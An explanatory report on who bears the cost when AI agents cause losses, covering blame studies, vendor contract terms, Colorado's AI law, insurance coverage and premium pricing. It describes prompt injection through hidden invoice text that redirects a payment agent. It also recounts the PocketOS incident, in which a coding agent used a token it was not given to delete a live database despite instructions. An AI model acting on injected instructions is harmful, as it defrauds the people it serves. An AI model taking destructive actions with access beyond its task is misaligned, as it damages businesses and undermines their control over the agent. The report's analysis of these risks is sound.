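Blame also depends on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. Each rating was on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings for the user and the AI need not add up to 100.

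| Version of the story | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, but barely changed further when it also chose the goal. The version in which the user orders the crime is close to ordinary misuse, and the other two describe model faults, so most people roughly separated misuse from model faults, as incident investigators try to do. But a user who had asked only for money still scored about 50 for both cause and blame.

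People did not treat the AI quite like a person. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI ordered the hacking and a man carried it out. Participants rated the man 84 as a cause, compared with 62 for the AI when it had followed the same order.

Yao proposes that courts, too, should ask who planned the harmful step. If the user controlled each step, Yao would treat the AI as a tool and apply the ordinary law on defective products and warnings. If the agent changed its own goals without checking with the user, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a private errand, and would apply strict product liability. Courts would use the agent's log to find where it left the task. This is a sensible way to divide fault between a user and a developer, but in a prompt injection a third person plans the harmful step.

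Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In the version where the AI decided to hack, the developer had skipped safety tests that could have predicted the failure. The developer scored 82 as a cause and the AI 73, which was not significantly lower than before. The user's score fell from 51 to 38, even though the new story also included criticism of the user for going shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised.

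When the user had ordered the crime, adding the developer did not lower the user's score as a cause. A careless developer therefore seems to make people hold an innocent user less responsible, but not a guilty one. The developer in these stories was always at fault, so the results do not show how people would judge one that had tested its model properly. The comparison also uses groups from separate studies, and the drop from 51 to 38 was only just statistically significant.

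### From short stories to real trials

Both experiments used *vignettes*, short invented stories that vary a few details, so the researchers could learn which detail changes people's judgments. Real verdicts can't show this, because no two trials have the same facts and verdict forms don't let jurors assign fault to the AI.

The same control makes vignettes poor predictors of a particular trial. Participants read in a paragraph that the AI had decided to hack a bank, or that a company had skipped its tests. In court, the parties would argue about those facts for weeks, using logs that may not show what the model received. Lawyers and expert witnesses would try to shift the blame, and the jurors would reach a verdict together. The participants decided alone, online, for small payments. Those in the mock-juror study all had a university degree.

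Some jurors will probably want to blame the AI, and a developer's known carelessness will probably influence them. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. Many disputes between developers and deployers will never reach a jury, because their contracts require private arbitration.

### How contracts move the cost

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. A *liability cap* limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain both, and they favour the developer when an agent goes wrong.

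| Situation | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|
| Someone sues the customer for infringing intellectual property | Anthropic covers the customer, with exceptions |
| Someone sues Anthropic over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks the usage policy | The customer covers Anthropic |
| The customer claims its own losses from Anthropic | At most the fees of the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or data |
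| A dispute under the contract | An arbitrator decides, without a jury |

Suppose the developer in the bookkeeping case used these terms, and the firm had paid it $6,000 in fees over the past year. The client never signed the contract, so it can still sue the developer. Under several liability, with a share for the thief, the developer owes the client $10,000. But "inputs" covers whatever the firm submits to the model, which would include the thief's invoice, so the developer can ask the firm to reimburse that amount. This would bring the firm's total to $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer could try to pass the full $100,000 on to the firm.

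The cap does not apply to indemnities, so it does not help the firm here. But it limits the firm's claim for its own losses to $6,000, even if the developer was negligent.

The firm could contest the indemnity, which does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the developer's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. Negligence is not on that list, but US courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. An arbitrator might well decide that a clause about inputs was not meant to cover a weak model.

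Contract terms also give the developer a reason to call an incident a jailbreak. Developers' usage policies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, and Anthropic holds its customers responsible for users who break its policy. If a member of the public jailbreaks a shop's chatbot and a third person is harmed, the shop may have to cover the developer's liability as well as its own. If the same output came from a model fault that no input provoked, the developer has a much weaker claim against the shop.

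OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the user responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, including payments. The user must give the agent suitable limits, supervise it and report errors to the bank. The section on agents contains no exception for an agent that an attacker has hijacked. For business customers, OpenAI covers claims that the model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, unless the customer or its users disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

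Liability caps can be very low. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that supply product listings, limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment because they expect the two companies to negotiate it. That expectation is realistic for a bank buying AI services at scale. A small bookkeeping firm usually accepts the standard terms, and Anthropic's terms can take effect as soon as a customer starts using the service.

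Contracts between companies do not bind an injured stranger. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the victim can hold all companies liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, whatever they agreed between themselves.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, includes a rule for dividing fault between AI companies. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 act. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) recounts that the earlier act had drawn pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit that led to a halt in its enforcement.

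The new law requires courts to determine the relative fault of developers and deployers, but it gives no formula. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to, and the software materially influenced the decision. The law leaves existing rules on joint and several liability unchanged. A court can shift fault to the person who sues only if existing law already allows it.

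The law voids any indemnity that would make one company pay for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A developer can still rely on one if the deployer used the software for a purpose the developer had not intended and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Insurance against discrimination claims remains legal. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

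Both companies must also keep records of their compliance for at least three years. The developer's records must include version identifiers and change logs, which could help a court work out whose change caused a discriminatory result. The EU's AI Act requires keeping logs for only six months, though they would contain more detail about individual events.

The rules on fault and indemnities apply only to lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance and health care. They do not cover a misdirected payment or a deleted database. They would rarely apply when a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, because a rival who loses the job as a result has been treated unfairly but not discriminated against on grounds such as race or sex. If an outsider tampered with hiring software so that it rejected women, the court would have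 to divide the fault between developer and deployer, but the law does not specify whether the outsider gets a share.

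## Which insurance policy pays

A company left with a loss, whether because a court assigned it or because the thief disappeared, will usually try to claim on its insurance. It may hold several policies, each covering only certain kinds of events and losses. The company would claim for the tampered invoice and the ambiguous invoice under different policies, and in either case it could find that none of its own policies pays.

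### Four policies and two invoices

A *cyber policy* pays for investigating an attack, restoring data, replacing lost income and settling claims from people whose data leaked. A *crime policy* reimburses stolen money. *Technology errors-and-omissions* (E&O) insurance covers a technology supplier against customers' claims that its product or service failed. Bookkeepers and other professionals buy similar cover, called *professional liability insurance*. *Commercial general liability* insurance covers claims for injury, damage to physical property and a short list of other wrongs, such as libel.

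The table assumes typical policy wording with no special terms on AI. The company that owes the supplier $50,000 holds the first two policies, and the seller of the payment agent holds the other two.

| Policy | What the policyholder must prove | Tampered invoice | Ambiguous invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A security event, and a loss of a kind the policy lists | Open to dispute | Probably not covered |
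| Crime | Fraud or theft that directly caused the loss of money | Probably the best claim, though the agent's role complicates it | Not covered |
| Technology E&O | A customer's claim that the product or service was faulty | Covered if the customer alleges weak protection | Covered |
| General liability | Injury, physical damage or one of the listed wrongs | Not covered | Not covered |

Most cyber policies require a *security event*, typically unauthorised access or an attack on a system. Proving one may not be enough to recover the $50,000, because many insurers cover stolen money only under an optional extension with its own lower limit.

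The E&O policy is the only one of the four that could cover both invoices. It pays only if the company first makes a claim against the seller, and the seller's contract may cap that claim. In the interview *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says that E&O policies usually apply to claims made during the policy period. If the agent misdirects a payment in November and the company makes a claim in March, the seller needs a policy that is in force in March and doesn't exclude errors from as far back as November.

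Under US and English law, the policyholder generally has to prove that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Missing logs therefore hurt the company most when it claims on its own policies. If it saved neither the invoice file nor the context window, it cannot show that there was a thief, and its crime claim fails. Its complaint against the seller may survive, because the agent paid the wrong account whether or not there was a thief. The company may tell its crime insurer that a thief caused the loss and tell the seller that the agent did. Both statements can be true, but the insurer and the seller will each cite what the company told the other.

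A company can also lose its claim because of what it wrote in its insurance application. Insurers now ask for records of how a company supervises its AI, and Zorz reports Halbreich's warning that the company's answers can become warranties, which are promises that let an insurer refuse to pay if they are broken. A company that wrote "a person approves every payment" might lose its cover under either version if no one had approved this payment.

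### Whether an injected instruction is unauthorised access

The thief broke into the supplier's email but not into the company's systems. The company had invited suppliers to email their invoices, and its agent opened this one as usual and ordered the payment with credentials the company had given it. An insurer could therefore argue that all access to the company's systems was authorised.

New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Universal American v. National Union* (2015). Health care providers had used a health insurer's computer system to submit claims for treatment that nobody received, which cost the insurer more than $18 million. The insurer's own policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data. The court held that the phrase covered hacking but not false information from people who were entitled to use the system.

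In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court applied New York law and found for the policyholder. Thieves had sent emails with code that made the company's email system display an executive as the sender, and employees wired them about $4.8 million. The court treated the disguising code as a fraudulent entry of data. It also rejected the insurer's argument that the employees' role in making the transfer made the loss indirect.

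The white text resembles both cases. Like the false health claims, it arrived through a channel that the company had opened to suppliers. But the thief also hid it from people and wrote it to change what a program did, like the code in the emails. *Medidata* seems the closer comparison, and US courts usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it. If the thief had written "we have changed banks" in black type, the company's claim under such wording would be weaker, because that would be a conventional lie, even though the agent's mistake would be the same.

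Using an agent instead of a clerk also changes the crime claim. The argument about employees no longer applies, because no person was involved between the fraud and the payment. But insurers commonly cover deception under a separate "social engineering" extension, which pays when an employee acts in good faith on a fraudulent instruction, whereas here the thief deceived a program. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

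*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this same question, whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, as an example of unclear cover. No court appears to have ruled on it, or on any disputed insurance claim for a loss that an AI agent caused. One reason may be that there have been few such claims. *How rogue AI could trigger liability disputes for brokers* (Hughes, December 2026) still described rogue agents in British insurance broking as largely theoretical.

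### The PocketOS deletion, a loss with no attacker

The ambiguous invoice involves no thief, and the agent used access the company had deliberately given it. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, actually had a similar loss. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the loss to 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and Cursor found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also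 delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups.

The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion but says Railway recovered all the data from separate disaster backups kept elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. Some later accounts leave this out. In August, Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, still described the backups as lost. The recovery matters for insurance because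 it left little to claim for restoring data. The remaining losses were a few days of disruption, the staff's extra work and any compensation due to the rental firms.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system carried out the request because the token was valid, as it would have for a person. Salangsang concludes that a cyber policy may not be triggered without an attacker. PocketOS could reply that nobody had given the agent this token for this task, and that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Many cyber policies cover an employee who misuses the company's systems, but an agent is not an employee, and this one was working for PocketOS with PocketOS's own token. The insurer seems to have the better argument on access.

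PocketOS might do better with *system failure* cover, which many cyber insurers offer as an extra. It pays for lost income and data recovery after an accidental breakdown, often including one caused by an operator's mistake, and does not require an attacker. It would not help the company that paid the ambiguous invoice, because none of its systems stopped working.

Liability insurance might also pay. If the rental firms claimed against PocketOS, they would only have to allege that its service had failed, which is what a technology E&O policy covers. PocketOS could in turn claim against Cursor or Railway, both of which Crane blames. Crane wrote that no Railway token could be limited to one purpose. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the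 work required. Crane mentions contacting lawyers in the post, but not an insurance claim.

### What insurers said in August 2026

Reuters interviewed eight executives and several analysts about this gap for an article that Claims Journal ran in full as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Beazley, QBE and MSIG were among the insurers reviewing their cyber policy wording. Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions.

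QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. A spokesperson for Beazley said that customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that the company was developing new cover. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells insurance for AI errors, thought cyber policies would "absolutely" cover some losses from agents. He saw cases with no conventional attacker, and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials, as harder.

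Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for costly decisions by an agent acting as designed. Some insurers may classify such a decision as a non-cyber event. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) similarly suggests that a poor decision within the authority someone gave the system may look more like a professional liability loss.

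"As designed" is hard to apply to a product designed to make its own choices. The payment agent was built to find an account number on an invoice and pay it, and it did so with the ambiguous invoice, but its developer did not intend it to choose the old number. An insurer that wanted to avoid the claim would describe the design broadly, while the policyholder would describe it narrowly. An investigator might also find that the model "worked as built", which the null hypothesis described earlier allows for. The company could then lose its cyber cover even if the investigator meant only that nobody had attacked the model.

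According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard cyber policies commonly cover attacks in which a criminal uses AI against the policyholder, but often exclude or fail to mention harm caused by the policyholder's own AI. The Hugging Face intrusion fell into both categories.

### Silent AI exposure

*Silent AI exposure* is the possibility that a policy covers an AI loss when its wording neither includes nor excludes AI. All four policies in the table above are silent on AI. The customer therefore does not know whether it has cover, and the insurer may owe money for a risk it never charged for.

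The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it gains if customers think their ordinary policies are inadequate, though researchers from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to its study. Rosanes also cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

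Leung and colleagues tried to map which AI threats insurers cover. They listed 55 threats, from prompt injection to dependence on a single model supplier, and 26 insurance products: 14 that offer AI cover, 6 older types of policy and 6 sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination of threat and product, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and trade press, and settled disagreements by discussion.

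| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

The coders based the 52.7% on insurers' web pages. They counted a threat as covered if the page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that the page left out. Leung and colleagues describe the figure as an upper limit and expect that coding from actual contracts would give a substantially smaller one. They had no data on paid claims, because none of the AI products has a published claims record, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of AI claims that insurers would pay.

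The coding is more useful for comparing threats. Prompt injection is coded as covered by the AI products of Armilla, Munich Re, AIUC and Testudo, and as unclear under technology E&O. The next table compares three other threats. Goal hijacking is what the thief's white text does to the payment agent. The closest category to an agent's own error is "rogue agents", which are agents that depart from their intended function.

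| Threat | AI products that cover it (of 14) | Standard cyber policy | Technology E&O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | 6 | Covers | Unclear |
| Model drift | 7 | No position | Unclear |
| Rogue agents | 5 | No position | Unclear |

*Model drift* is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the training data becomes outdated. It has about as many specialist products as the other two threats, but the standard cyber policy covers only goal hijacking, the threat that involves an attacker. This agrees with what insurers told Reuters. The "covers" code for goal hijacking is somewhat doubtful, though, because Leung and colleagues, in explaining the codes, leave open whether a cyber policy covers prompt injection.

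They also consider whether cover for prompt injection might move from cyber policies to specialist AI policies, because some AI insurers describe a successful attack as a failure of the model's performance. They think cyber policies are more likely to remain the main cover, with AI policies adding to them, because cyber insurers have absorbed new methods of attack before, such as ransomware, and many attacks on AI systems still involve stolen passwords and data. A move to AI policies would have one advantage for policyholders, since a policy that pays whenever the model performs badly does not require anyone to prove whether an attacker was involved.

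The number of insurance products covering a threat is a poor guide to how often it causes harm. In a companion paper, the same research group compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. A model that slowly gets worse is unlikely to make the news, so the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that drift is harmless. Munich Re has sold cover for drift since 2018.

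### Exclusions for generative AI

Where policies don't mention AI, insurers can add wording that either excludes or covers it, and they are doing both. Verisk, a US company that drafts standard policy forms, released optional exclusions for general liability policies, and these took effect on 1 January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

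Neither form affects the $50,000 payment, because a general liability policy would not have covered it. The forms matter more when an AI system injures or defames someone. Rosanes mentions Wolf River Electric, a solar installer that is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI search summaries. A small business whose own chatbot made such statements would normally claim on its general liability policy, and either form could exclude that claim.

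How much the forms exclude depends on the phrase "arising out of", which many US courts read broadly. Suppose a warehouse agent sends a forklift down an aisle and it injures a worker. If the model misread the schedule, the injury arises out of generative AI. It probably also does if an attacker planted the instruction in a delivery note. Under a broad exclusion, the policyholder therefore loses its cover whichever of these was the cause. Leung and colleagues counted only 3 of the 55 threats as clearly within the Verisk forms, but they expect the forms to reach further in practice. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* notes that courts have not settled how broadly such exclusions apply.

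The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. Leung and colleagues coded it as excluding 39 of the 55 threats. Such an exclusion would seriously reduce cover for the bookkeeping firm in the earlier example, because its professional liability policy would otherwise be the natural one to pay its client's claim. PYMNTS also cites a Financial Times report that insurers are moving to cap payouts for AI losses in cyber policies.

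Customers may not notice these changes, because insurers usually make them by adding a page at renewal. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company has an interest in the subject because it sells evidence about AI risks to insurers. Leung and colleagues' counts do not show which change is faster.

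### Products that name model error

Several insurers now sell *affirmative cover*, which names AI losses as insured. Their products work in different ways.

- **Performance guarantees.** Under Munich Re's aiSure, an AI supplier guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee.
- **Liability for AI errors.** Armilla names "AI Model Error Liability" and "AI Agent Failures" among the risks it covers, with limits of up to $25 million since January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit of the agent.
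- **Additions to professional policies.** The broker Founder Shield includes "AI malfunction and hallucination" in policies for losses that a firm's technology causes its clients, according to The Star.
- **Additions to cyber policies.** Salangsang describes wording under which a security failure that AI caused is still a security failure, and a deepfake instruction can trigger cover for fraudulent transfers.

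The second and third kinds of policy fit the ambiguous invoice best, because they cover a model's error without requiring an attack. But both are liability insurance, so they would pay if the company claimed against the agent's seller, or if a client claimed against the bookkeeping firm. They would not normally reimburse a company for money its own agent sent away. The additions to cyber policies help mainly with the tampered invoice, and they don't settle the dispute over unauthorised access unless the wording mentions prompt injection.

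A policy can also pay less for an AI claim than its total limit suggests. Salangsang gives the example of a cyber programme with a $5 million limit that might pay only $500,000 for such a claim. That would still cover either invoice, but perhaps not the losses of a company whose agent had deleted its customers' records.

### NotPetya and cover that depends on the attacker

Insurers have argued over attribution before. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and disabled computers at companies around the world. The drug maker Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack in February 2018. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government.

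A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required a link to military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a commercial company through accounting software, even if a hostile state was responsible. Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

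The insurers' defence depended on who the attacker was, which made no difference under the old wording, and the industry then changed that wording. Leung and colleagues trace the term "silent cyber" to NotPetya and describe how Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, pushed insurers to state explicitly whether their policies included or excluded cyber losses. In August 2022, Lloyd's also told its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from their separate cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. The required exclusion applies to attacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function, such as a government hacker shutting down a country's banks, but not to a government hacker tampering with a single invoice.

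Lloyd's also required these policies to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. The first model clauses gave the most weight to the attribution made by the government of the country where the affected computers were. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference.

Insurers that treat attacks and model faults differently will need a similar clause, but it will be harder to write. Governments sometimes announce who was behind a major cyberattack, but no government will investigate a $50,000 payment. The policy would have to name an investigator and list the records that the company must keep, starting with the context window. It would also have to specify what happens if the attribution changes after the insurer has paid. At Hugging Face, an unknown intruder was identified within five days as another company's agents.

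## How insurers price attacks and model faults

An insurer that covers attacks and model faults on different terms needs a price for each. It can set those prices only from incidents that someone has already sorted into the two categories, so attribution mistakes carry over into premiums.

Insurers start with the *expected loss*, which is how often incidents happen multiplied by their average cost. They divide this by the number of customers to get the *pure premium*, the amount that would just cover claims in an average year. They then add their expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

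### What labelling errors do to a premium

Suppose 1,000 companies each insure one payment agent. In a year the agents have 10 attacks and 30 model faults, each costing $50,000. The pure premium for attacks is 10 × $50,000 / 1,000 = $500 per agent, and for faults it is 30 × $50,000 / 1,000 = $1,500. Suppose also that investigators record one of the attacks as a fault and six of the faults as attacks.

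| | Attacks | Model faults | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| True pure premium | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Recorded number | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Pure premium from the records | $750 | $1,250 | $2,000 |

An insurer that covers both categories collects $2,000 per agent with or without the attribution errors. The errors raise the attack premium by half but lower the fault premium by only a sixth, because attacks are the smaller group.

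An insurer that covers only attacks is more exposed to labeling mistakes. If it charges the correct premium of $500 but pays claims according to the mistaken labels, it collects $500,000 and pays out $750,000. If the mistakes are in its historical data and it investigates new claims correctly, it charges $750, pays out $500,000 and may lose its customers to a competitor with better records. Bad historical data are more dangerous for an insurer that covers only faults, because it would collect $1.25 million and pay out $1.5 million.

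The errors also affect which precautions insurers reward. A filter that stops half of all attacks saves $250 per agent in claims, but according to the records it saves $375. An insurer might therefore offer a $300 discount for it and lose $50 on every agent.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the incidents are independent, the number of attacks typically varies from year to year by about 3 (32% of the average), and the number of faults by 5 or 6 (18%). Cover for attacks therefore needs a larger margin in proportion to its price. Insuring more agents reduces this percentage variation, but it does not correct labelling errors that go in the same direction every year.

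### Why a policyholder may shade the log

The errors in the example would be plausible if most of the companies held cyber policies that pay only for attacks. Such a company gets nothing for an ambiguous invoice and perhaps $50,000 for a tampered one, and it usually keeps the records that show which kind it was. Without forging anything, it could describe the old account number in the footer as a suspected injection and fail to save the context window that would have shown whether it was one.

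Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that without compulsory records, an insurer's claims staff would have little evidence except the policyholder's account. They want insurers to require logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls before any loss occurs.

Liability insurance, by contrast, tempts companies to hide or destroy evidence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, without reducing any harm. Trout also cites research that found some cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information. A company that wants detailed evidence of an attacker when it claims for its own stolen money may prefer to have no log when a client sues it.

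Insurers could get some of the data from sources other than the customer. Trout and colleagues propose that model developers and cloud companies send insurers figures on each customer's usage, model version and blocked requests. Customers could not easily distort these figures, but developers have their own interest in whether an incident is labeled an attack or a model fault.

### Why past losses predict faults better than attacks

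Model faults tend to recur more often the more a model is used. A company that processes twice as many invoices will encounter about twice as many ambiguous ones, so its expected losses from faults roughly double. Trout and colleagues therefore prefer to measure exposure by the number of calls to the model rather than by the company's size or revenue.

Attackers choose their targets, so the ten attacks in the example would not fall evenly on the 1,000 companies. A thief who can tamper with one invoice will prefer a large one, sent to a company whose agent is easy to fool. Attackers also change their methods when a defence stops the old ones. If the developer instead teaches the agent to ask which account number is current, a supplier's confusing template will not change to get around that fix.

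Fault rates can still change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and expect tables of past losses to go out of date fast. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect fewer failures from lack of ability as models improve, but think failures from models pursuing the wrong goals could increase. A single fault rate would average these two trends.

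Attacks and model faults can also affect many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One faulty update could cause the same mistake at thousands of companies, and one universal jailbreak or self-spreading prompt injection could hijack thousands of agents. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none had caused a major loss when the study appeared. The risk is reduced because many companies keep a second developer's model as a backup and developers often fix flaws quickly.

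Insurance normally works because the average loss becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove that this stops working when a shared failure can hit everyone. However many customers there are, the variance of the average loss does not fall below

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here q is the yearly probability of the shared failure, μ₀ is the average loss per customer in an ordinary year, and μ₁ is the average in a year with the failure.

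In the invented example, μ₀ is $2,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a flaw in a shared model costs 200 of the 1,000 companies another $50,000 each, which makes μ₁ $12,000. This adds only $200 to the pure premium, but the standard deviation of the average loss can no longer fall below $1,400 per agent. Without the shared flaw, it would be about $316 with 1,000 agents and $32 with 100,000. An insurer with less than $12,000 available per agent would run out of money in about one year in 50, no matter how many customers it had.

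Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses that originate in the developer's model. This protects the insurer, but it also requires determining whether a loss came from the developer's model or the deployer's configuration. They concede that this is often impossible without proper logs.

### The rating factors in the proposed insurance stack

Trout, the lead author of both works with that name, works for the agent insurer AIUC. The 2026 study proposes an *AI insurance stack* of eight linked parts, from a shared incident database to claims handling. Pricing is one of them, and the study gives a schematic formula:

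premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three factors give the expected loss. The other three adjust it for the agent's design, the customer's line of business and the risk of shared failures. Trout and colleagues give no values for these adjustments.

| Factor | Proposed evidence | What an insurer can measure today |
|---|---|---|
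| Severity | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, and red teaming | Some of it; data on AI losses are scarce |
| Probability | Tests of the agent on its normal work | The rate of faults in the tests |
| Exposure | Number of calls to the model | Most of it, if the customer or developer shares the data |
| System | Autonomy, permissions and safeguards | The features, but not how much each reduces losses |
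| Sector | The work the agent does | The sector, but not the right adjustment |
| Accumulation | Scenarios of shared failures | Very little |

*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Trout and colleagues use it to estimate how bad a loss could get, and they use tests under normal conditions to estimate how often the agent fails. This approach works well for model faults, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks will occur. For example, an insurer can learn from testing that an agent misdirects 2% of tampered invoices, but not how many invoices thieves will tamper with next year. The insurer has to assume that number or wait for claims.

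The case for adjusting premiums to safeguards is stronger, because insurers already do it elsewhere. Engineering reports can change a nuclear plant's premium by up to about 40%, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Trout and colleagues would give more credit to a defence that by design keeps untrusted text from controlling the agent than to a filter that tries to recognise malicious text, because a creative attacker can get past the filter.

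### Pricing an agent by its actions

Xu and colleagues tried to calculate such prices in dollars. Their method, *trace-economic underwriting*, estimates the expected claim from a single run of an agent, using its trajectory log together with facts about the customer:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim and S is the size of the loss. D is the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays first), C is the most the policy pays, and ρ is the share of the rest that the customer also pays. E is the average over possible losses. The factor v, between 0 and 1, is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused the loss.

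Suppose a run has a 4% chance of a $50,000 loss, and the customer has an 80% chance of proving its claim (v = 0.8). The policy has a $10,000 deductible, a $100,000 limit and a 10% customer share. The expected claim is 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $1,152. If poor logs reduced v to 0.4, the expected claim would halve to $576, so bad record-keeping would make the insurance cheaper.

The probability p comes from a risk score for each action, which depends on five things: whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the run it happened, and how clearly the log connects it to the harm. The other four are multiplied by the first, so an action that leaves nothing to undo, such as reading a file, scores zero.

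In the researchers' worked example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without testing the change on a copy. The change scores 0.621 and brings the estimated probability of failure to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium also includes a margin based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, here $18,327:

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

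Few companies would pay that much to insure against a $29,200 loss. The score is more useful as a warning, because a rule that stops any run scoring above 15% would have held the change for review.

The formula has no term for an attacker. The tampered and ambiguous invoices lead to the same tool calls, so they get the same score. Xu and colleagues leave attacks such as hidden triggers in a model out of the ordinary loss estimates, and handle them through exclusions and fresh assessments of the contract. They therefore mainly price the risk of an agent's own errors.

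Most of the dollar figures are assumptions, because no insurer has published a history of claims for AI agents.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents' actions, main pricing test | Simulated: five sets of 5,000 runs |
| Agents' actions, second test | Measured: 1,000 real runs of coding agents |
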